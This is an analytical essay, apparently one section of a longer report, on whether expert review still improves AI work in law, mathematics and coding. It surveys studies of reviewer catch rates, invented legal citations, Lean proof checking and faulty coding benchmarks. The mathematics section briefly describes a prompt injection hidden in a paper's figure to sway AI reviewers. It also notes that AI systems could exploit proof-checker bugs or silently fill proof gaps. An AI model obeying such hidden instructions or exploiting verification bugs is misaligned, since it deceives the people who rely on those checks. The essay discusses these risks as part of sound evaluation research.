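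Randomised trials have mostly measured what AI adds to law students' work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports larger gains from OpenAI's o1-preview and from Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources before answering. That trial involved 127 students, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* (2025). Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that quality improved considerably on four of the six tasks, but not on the contract-drafting task.

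The last task in a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota was close to the reverse of expert review of AI answers. About 100 students had 20 minutes to revise their own legal memos with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that many of the memos got slightly worse. AI tended to help the weakest students and could lower the quality of the strongest students' work.

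### Applying rules and predicting decisions

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors answered questions of the kind first-year students ask in office hours. The professors then compared their colleagues' answers with answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, without knowing which were which. In 2,918 comparisons, they chose the AI's answer 75% of the time, and about 73–74% of the time on questions that asked how the law applies to a set of facts. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers.

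The best professor did about as well as the models, while another had nearly 40% of their answers flagged as harmful. The value of a law professor's review would therefore depend heavily on which professor gave it. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other measurable features of style explained only part of the AI's lead.

Models have looked much weaker when writing like judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber graded models on the chamber's own qualifying exam. The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. In *LexGenius* (2025), 12 models also scored below human experts, particularly on legal ethics and judicial practice. These results and the answers that the contracts professors preferred are all about a year old, so the difference is more likely to come from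 the task than from the age of the models. Explaining a doctrine to a student is easier than writing a judgment.

A model's confidence is an unreliable guide to which legal answers need review. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three products on 60 problems in Indian contract law and counted answers that were both confident and wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave four such answers, Perplexity gave nine and Meta AI gave 19. Meta AI often applied rules that an amendment had replaced, while reporting an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10. Lawyers who checked only the answers a product was unsure about would have missed every confident error.

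Reading a model's argument may not help much in judging its prediction either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had people rate how thoroughly a model reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 ratings, thoroughness had almost no correlation with whether the model predicted the court's decision correctly (*r* = 0.08). No recent study seems to have asked lawyers and language models to predict the same undecided cases, so we don't know which is more accurate or whether a lawyer's review would help.

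### Why legal answers are hard to score

Some legal questions, such as whether a statute exists, have a plain answer, but Salinas and colleagues point out that on many others two opposing answers can both be good. When several of their professors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 65% of the time on applying law to facts and 77% on policy questions. Even if one answer in each pair were better, professors who agree 65% of the time could pick it no more than about 81% of the time on average, under the square-root limit that Xu and colleagues proved. A catch rate measured against one professor's choices would therefore depend partly on which professor it was.

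Detailed marking criteria can reduce disagreement. Law professors grade exams in very different ways, but AI and human grades come close together when both follow a detailed rubric, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*. However, a grader following a rubric may give no credit for a good argument that the rubric's author didn't think of. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no accepted measure of a good contract. It also describes a Thomson Reuters research tool that made things up on 33% of the questions in an academic study but had an error rate of 10% in the company's own tests. The choice of questions may explain the difference, but the company didn't publish the questions it used.

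A court's decision is an imperfect answer key because it settles only the case decided, even though it is an outcome rather than an opinion about an answer. Another judge might have accepted the losing argument, and a higher court might still do so. Whether a model predicted the winner therefore doesn't establish whether it reasoned well.

Consistency is easier to measure than correctness, and models do well on it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found much more disagreement among people than among models on questions that legal texts leave open. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in experiments on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules the same way every time, without error.

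A model can apply a rule consistently in cases where a good judge would depart from it. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the judges' behaviour. Which decisions count as errors depends on whether sympathy should matter in law. Whoever writes the answer key has to decide this, and the measured parity date depends on the decision. Posner thinks law students also apply rules rigidly, and that few people would want them as judges. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue more broadly that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

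### Invented citations as a test of review

Lawyers can't reasonably disagree about whether a cited case exists, so invented citations are a good test of whether anyone checked a filing. The problem became famous in 2023, when a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. By November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide involving invented material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

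The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The catch rate can't be calculated from these counts, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, but the counts show that hundreds of lawyers failed at a check that requires no legal judgement. A free program from Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Catching these errors is therefore a poor reason to keep an expert reviewer.

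Other errors take more than a lookup to catch. A cited case may be real but not support the point it is cited for, and a reviewer has to read it carefully to find out. To check whether a court has since overturned a case, lawyers use a citator, a database that tracks later decisions. Hicks also describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Noticing these mistakes takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

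Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nothing in a draft points to a controlling decision the model missed, so a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. As models stop inventing cases, omissions and weak arguments will probably make up more of the remaining errors, and lawyers' catch rates could fall even if they review as carefully as before.

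### Too few dates for a trend

Any estimate of when expert review stops improving AI answers in law would be a guess, because fitting a trend would take several dates on which similar lawyers reviewed model answers to the same questions. The Los Angeles experiment provides one date, and its reviewers were students. The two Vals AI reports are only months apart and differ in their tasks, products, lawyers and scoring. Salinas and colleagues used an AI judge to extend their ranking to newer models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first. Every model beat the professors on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of these scores measures what a professor's review would add.

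In the missing study, practising lawyers would answer a fixed, unpublished set of questions, then review the answers of each new generation of models. Other specialists would score the answers before and after review, without knowing which had been reviewed. The study should report questions with settled answers separately and include drafts with known omissions. A cheaper start would be to repeat the Los Angeles experiment on the same 168 test cases, using experienced court attorneys as reviewers and replacing GPT-4.1 with a current model. Adding a group of students would show how much of any change came from the model and how much from the reviewers' experience.

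## Mathematics

Producing a proof and checking one are different skills, and AI has overtaken mathematicians at producing proofs on many problems. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 6% of the full list, none of which mathematicians had solved. The parity date has passed on these problems, but whether review still adds accuracy depends on how well mathematicians can tell the model's correct proofs from its incorrect ones.

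### Grading proofs written in prose

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, so a grader has to decide whether each gap is harmless. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) describes a collection of more than 5,000 proofs that language models wrote for problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, with human verdicts on their correctness. A small model trained on these verdicts judged proofs about as well as much larger models, matching Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly matching GPT-5, the best model in the comparison.

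Models grade better with a marking scheme. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had models derive a rubric from reference solutions to each problem and then grade in several steps. This brought the models' marks closer to human marks, both on 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and on answers to the 2025 international and US olympiads. The method would be harder to apply to a new theorem, which has no reference solution.

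Both studies use human verdicts as the answer key, so they can show that models approach human graders but not that models surpass them. An agreement rate also combines two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong proof and rejecting a right one, so it doesn't give a catch rate or a false-override rate.

Under some assumptions, agreement between graders gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) cites agreement of about 90.4% when competition graders mark proofs simply right or wrong. If two graders are equally accurate and err independently, each must be right about 95% of the time. Because a grader rejects a wrong proof instead of replacing it, *c* here is the share of wrong proofs rejected, *f* is the share of right proofs rejected, and accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. If graders err equally often on right and wrong proofs, *c* is about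 95% and *f* is about 5%. By the break-even formula, using such a grader is more accurate than accepting every proof only if fewer than about 95% of the proofs are right.

That is probably too harsh on mathematicians who referee research, because they have to name the step that fails, not just give a mark, and the author can reply with the missing argument. A mathematician who objects to a sound step therefore usually finds out, whereas a physician who overrules a right diagnosis may never do so. If this exchange brings *f* close to zero, review improves accuracy as long as it catches any errors.

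Model graders can also be manipulated in ways that a person reading the page wouldn't notice. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Someone could hide the same instruction in a proof.

Human graders' contribution is hard to isolate in research-level mathematics. For First Proof, a set of research problems, OpenAI had its model and ChatGPT go back and forth to verify and tidy the proofs. For some problems, people then chose the best of a few attempts. Measuring what those people added would require a score for every attempt, including the ones they did not choose.

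### The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after posting them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. It isn't clear whether an outside mathematician, someone at OpenAI or a model found the error, so the episode can't count as a success for human review. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that people would probably find more errors.

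If those 17 papers were the only faulty ones, the model would be 97.6% accurate. A grader who judged 95% of papers correctly would reject 16 of the 17 faulty papers, but also about 35 of the 705 good ones. Acting on every rejection would do more harm than good. But someone who could settle the grader's 51 objections, which is much less work than refereeing 722 papers, would identify 16 faulty papers and wrongly reject few good ones.

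Errors in one paper can also spread to others. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page paper in the release that settles Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The paper depends on two others from the same release. If each of the three independently had a 97.6% chance of being right, the result would have a 93% chance. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the papers that others rely on.

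According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. On its own this is weak evidence that Lean prevents errors, because all three papers failed from the same mistake, and a mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of being in one without code. The way Lean works is stronger evidence that it prevents errors.

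### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Lean, a system for checking proofs, dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean's purpose is to relieve a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can check every result they rely on. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof in Lean's programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results, many of which come from Mathlib, a library that human experts check carefully. If a step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

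People can use software such as Lean to check a proof they don't understand. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze still had small doubts about a theorem he had spent much of 2019 proving. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean, making only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

The kernel can also have faults. Xena notes that Lean has already had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through, and that AI systems may exploit any others. de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it independently. A false proof would then have to get past both checkers. Reviewers also need a computer that can run the check. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's writer to look at the 13 million lines of code, but the writer's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500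 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

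Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover that slip, because a false statement has no valid proof. A slip that makes the theorem weaker is more dangerous, since a valid proof of the weaker theorem will pass every check. One of OpenAI's papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

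Comparing a formal statement with the original can be quick or very slow. The formal statement in another of OpenAI's papers, on the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Leech and colleagues say this leaves little room for rigging. In October, the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups. That formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

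The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to a certain list. Xena considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that this statement of the theorem is right. If a definition described the wrong group, a real one could be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not rule out a definition that made the list too broad.

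A second formalisation could catch some of these mistakes. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient algebraic computation (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*). Both have Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). If the two teams wrote their definitions separately, a Lean proof that their statements are equivalent would be good evidence that neither statement contains a mistake.

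### Errors in the classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof that the list of these groups is complete fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

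Most of the errors this exposed in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom considered another 34 departures from the published record serious enough to call noteworthy. These affect at most 34 of the 500 articles, or about 7%. As with invented citations in legal filings, nobody counted the errors that reviewers caught earlier, so this number can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

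The most serious problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof is false, and that the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. So a false step had stood for 40 years in a published argument at the centre of one of the most famous proofs in mathematics. Specialists had found other problems themselves. Mathematicians announced the classification complete in 1983, but it still had a gap, which a 1,221-page work filled in 2004.

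Axiom worked on the repair with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the new argument builds on theory that Solomon published in 1976. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* as an alternative route to the same theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Mathematicians had therefore been right about the theorem but missed an error in its proof. A study of expert review in mathematics should score those two judgements separately.

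Formalisation now makes such a study practical. Mathematicians and models would each referee the same set of new prose proofs, which a team would then formalise. The results would provide an answer key, independent of both the mathematicians and the model graders, for measuring catch rates and false-override rates. The formalisers would have to report every departure from the text, because an AI that filled a gap without reporting it would hide the error the referees were supposed to find.

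### Papers whose authors may not understand them

A referee's objections are easy to settle only if someone can answer them, and a person who submits an AI-written paper may be unable to. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules partly for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

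For STOC 2027, authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, but by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. STOC had already offered authors an optional automated review for its 2026 edition, so it is not trying to keep AI out of checking papers.

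A video gives reviewers some idea of whether the author could defend a particular step of the proof. It can't show that the theorem is true, and a fluent speaker could probably explain a false one. The limit of five papers also saves reviewers time, which matters more when submissions double.

Catching errors is not the only reason to want human understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do new things, some of them practical, but acknowledges that people could leave that work to AI as well. Another reason is to judge which results matter, but importance has no answer key, so no one can show that a review makes these judgements more accurate. AI models have started making such judgements too, and produced the ranking of the 500 top open problems that Leech and colleagues use.

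### Where a mathematician's review still adds accuracy

Once Lean has accepted a proof, a mathematician who rereads the steps adds almost nothing to the accuracy of the result, so the zero-gain date for checking steps has passed. Mathematicians can probably still improve on AI proofs written in prose, but perhaps not for long. Axiom's agents formalised about 625 pages a day. If the roughly 400 OpenAI manuscripts without Lean code average 50 pages, a similar effort could formalise them in about a month, though it might take longer in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions.

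Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem is now the most valuable part of the review. About 13% of OpenAI's results with Lean code would have failed this check, while OpenAI corrected or withdrew only 2.4% of its manuscripts in the first days. Checking the statement also takes far less reading than checking the proof. For the classification, a mathematician would have to read 5,600 lines of definitions but could skip the other 43 million lines.

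Models may soon become better than mathematicians at this too. To find out, researchers could take correct formal statements, make small changes to some of them, like the zero in the Fermat example, and ask both mathematicians and models which ones are wrong. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show when mathematicians stop finding mistakes that the models miss.

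## Coding

Programmers routinely review each other's work. A programmer submits a change to a shared program as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it and approves it or asks for revisions. When a model writes the code, other models and automated tests can check it before any person sees it. A programmer's review then adds accuracy only if it finds defects that they all missed.

### The CriticGPT experiment

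By 2024, OpenAI had evidence that its contractors, working with a model, found no more bugs in short programs than the model found alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. To create an answer key, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. OpenAI asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

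Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time, even though a person had already found every bug in that set.

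The contractors made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have beaten the models, so the result applies to the contractors who rated ChatGPT's code, not to the best programmers.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. The edited critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own.

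A person can improve accuracy a lot just by deleting a critic's false alarms. Suppose a model's code is right 90% of the time and programmers act on every comment from the critic. The critic catches 60% of the faults, but its false alarms lead programmers to spoil 6% of the good code. By the break-even formula, the gain is 0.10 × 0.60 − 0.90 × 0.06, or 0.6 percentage points. If a person halves the false alarms without catching any new faults, the gain rises to 3.3 points.

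The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. A second human check would therefore have missed many of the problems.

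### Human and model reviewers since 2024

The programs in that experiment were short, and the critic couldn't look through a whole project, but today's coding agents can. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they have superseded human inspection, because a person reads only the changed lines while an agent can also read the full file, the tests and the history of every function involved. The agent can then write a fix and run the tests, at any hour.

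Those are good reasons to expect agents to catch more, but measured catch rates are still low. *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026) tests AI reviewers on 584 code changes that each contain a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects, and the study recommends using them to assist human reviewers, not to decide what to merge. This doesn't show that people would do better. Each defect is in the benchmark because somebody eventually found it, which is much more likely than a typical reviewer finding it on a first reading.

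Some defects seem especially hard for models to catch. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and found that they missed nearly all cases of two faults that make programs slow. In one, the program queries a database separately for every item on a list instead of once for the whole list. The output is correct, so an ordinary test passes, but the program may become unusable when the list grows. The study also found that Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model reviewed code better than its larger Sonnet 4.6, so a forecaster can't assume that catch rates rise with general ability.

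People and models also tend to comment on different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 447 improvements that human reviewers had suggested on 179 pull requests, then asked ChatGPT to review the same code. ChatGPT made only 10% of those suggestions. About 40% of its additional comments raised meaningful issues, and acting on the rest would have wasted a programmer's time. The low overlap suggests that a person and a model together find more than either does alone, though many of the human suggestions concerned quality, and the code may have worked without them.

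Models can also find fault too readily. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, which raises the false-override rate. Scoring reviewers by their number of plausible comments would hide this problem. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) instead checks whether the final program is correct and separately counts the programs a review fixed and the ones it broke, which gives *c* and *f*. The reviewers in that study were models working on programming-contest problems, but the same design with experienced programmers would give the numbers needed for a forecast.

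### Why passing tests is not the same as being correct

Tests are a weaker check than the formal proofs discussed under mathematics, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. McAleese and colleagues describe a case where ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". It would pass a test that requests one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder. But it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2", which an attacker could exploit.

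Most published scores for coding models come from tests. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, uses real problems from open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, a model receives a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix. The benchmark then checks the model's repair by running tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, which should still pass.

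OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks, in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models had seen some of the tasks in training and that many tests were faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), 35.5% of the audited tasks required function names that the description never mentioned, and 18.8% tested for features nobody had asked for.

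Those percentages mean at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark was faulty. A model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would have scored at most about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. The faults mattered much less when models failed half the tasks, because most of those failures were the models' own. By early 2026, faulty tests could have accounted for most of the remaining failures.

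OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Models that had scored about 70% on Verified scored about 23% on it. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that the company found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

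Newer benchmarks have replaced both. *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of autonomous coding. Because the two earlier benchmarks failed, some of the failures on this one may not be mistakes a programmer could fix, and some of the passing solutions may still need a reviewer.

Like other errors in an answer key, faulty tests can shift the measured parity date in either direction. Tests that miss faults also hide reviewers' fixes. If a programmer repaired the "/safedir" function, the test score would not change, because the function had already passed. In a study that uses only tests as its answer key, review may therefore appear to have stopped helping while reviewers are still fixing real defects.

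### What maintainers would accept

The people who maintain an open-source project apply a stricter standard than its tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

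The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem.

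Experts were therefore finding real defects that the tests had missed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. METR found weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than maintainers' approval rates, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

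The 68% baseline also shows how inconsistent good reviewers can be. If all 47 human repairs were sound, the maintainers had a false-override rate of 32%. Even if they caught every fault, review would improve accuracy only if fewer than about 76% of the submissions were right. Whoever wrote a sound repair can usually answer the objection, as a mathematician can answer a referee, so a wrong rejection mainly causes delay. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated checks. But an organisation that discarded every pull request its reviewers rejected would lose a lot of good code.

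### Steering a model and catching its errors

AI made 91.3% of Google DeepMind's internal code changes as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, according to figures published by the lab and reported by Huxiu. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the model over several rounds or rewrote important parts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly finds that people remain involved in AI research even as AI automates parts of it.

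A request counts as autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so 88% is not the share of changes in which an expert caught an error. If an engineer asks for a search box, then asks the model to include archived documents, and then asks it to move the box to the top of the page, those three rounds count as steering, even though the model did exactly what it was told each time. If an agent writes a change with a security flaw after one instruction, the change counts as autonomous whether or not a reviewer later finds the flaw.

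Some steering corrects errors, but the 88.1% figure combines those corrections with new instructions. Calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many errors nobody noticed. Steering could remain common long after the zero-gain date, because people would still have to tell a model what they want even if it never made a programming mistake.

### Reviewing more code in the same time

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, and that human developers review this code. If the same number of people have to review much more code, each change gets less attention.

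In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but much of the gain didn't reach the finished software because review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, attracted more comments and led to revisions more often. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on Developpez.com, reports that in a study of coding agents, review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled.

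Longer reviews suggest that many teams have so far let the extra work queue rather than approving it unread. More revision requests could mean that agents write worse code, that reviewers trust it less, or both. None of these figures measures the share of faults that reviewers catch, but a company that insists on faster reviews will probably lower that share, because finding a subtle fault takes time even for a skilled reviewer.

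In a hypothetical team, a model gets 90% of code changes right. A programmer with 30 minutes per change catches half of the faulty ones and spoils 2% of the good ones. When the number of changes triples, the programmer has an average of ten minutes for each and catches only 20% of the faulty ones.

| How the programmer spends the time | *c* on reviewed changes | *f* on reviewed changes | Gain across all changes |
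|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 30 minutes on every change | 50% | 2% | 3.2 points |
| After: 10 minutes on every change | 20% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| After: 30 minutes on a random third | 50% | 2% | 1.1 points |
| After: 30 minutes on the riskiest third | 50% | 2% | 3.7 points |

Almost all of the benefit disappears in the second row, even though the programmer and the model are as skilled as before. If the catch rate fell below 18%, review would make the code worse. However, a hurried programmer might also spoil less of the good code. If *f* fell in proportion to *c*, to 0.8%, the gain would be 1.3 points.

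The last row shows the case where a team can identify a riskier third of the changes, on which the model is right only 75% of the time, compared with 97.5% on the rest. Carefully reviewing that third then adds more than reviewing everything did before the volume rose. Reviewing every change can therefore stop improving results years before reviewing only the risky ones does. A team's ability to identify risky changes may matter more than the skill of its reviewers.

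### Bugs, security, design and fit with the request

Once tests and a good model have checked AI-written code, a programmer who reads it for *local bugs* (faults visible within a few lines) probably adds little. By mid-2024, OpenAI's contractors had stopped improving the catch rate on short programs, and models have become much stronger since. The programmer can still help by dismissing false alarms. More defects remain to be found in larger changes, where the best AI reviewers missed two-thirds of the known ones in *CR-Bench-v2*, but nobody has established how many of the remaining defects a programmer would find.

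Models may already be ahead of people in finding security flaws, mainly because they can cover more code. *Following Dragons* (2026) used code review comments to guide *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. People and a language model each traced the comments to the relevant code and marked what to test. The people's marks led to 31 bugs and the model's to 47. In the full run, the model located code for 74.8% of the security-related comments, compared with 31.6% for people. In a stage-by-stage comparison, however, the model was less accurate at finding the right code, and its work led to 24 bugs. Both people and the model relied on suspicions that reviewers had already written down.

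Models also appear to be finding flaws in software already in use. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google's model found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that AI has visibly changed the discovery of vulnerabilities, while progress in improving algorithms has not appreciably accelerated. A security reviewer can still be worth keeping after overall accuracy stops improving, since one missed flaw may do far more harm than many unnecessary revisions.

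A programmer's review probably still helps with design, meaning how well a change fits the rest of the program and how easily people can maintain it. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many working fixes on these grounds. But Anthropic's models improved at design between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code. Maintainers also disagree with decisions their own projects have made, so any forecast of when design review will stop helping would depend on whose judgment is used as the standard.

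How well a model can judge whether a program does what was requested depends on how much of the request is written down. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), an AI judge decided whether submitted programs broke explicit requirements and agreed with the majority of expert annotators 85.2% of the time. Models will probably soon check programs against written requirements as well as programmers do, if they don't already. When the request leaves something out, the person who made it can often see that the result is wrong even if it passes every test, whether or not they can program.

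## Science question answering

AI developers have tested their models on GPQA, a set of science questions, for three years. The results show clearly when models matched experts, but not when expert review stops improving a model's answers, because the experts in these tests answered the questions themselves and never reviewed a model's answers.

### How specialists wrote and checked GPQA

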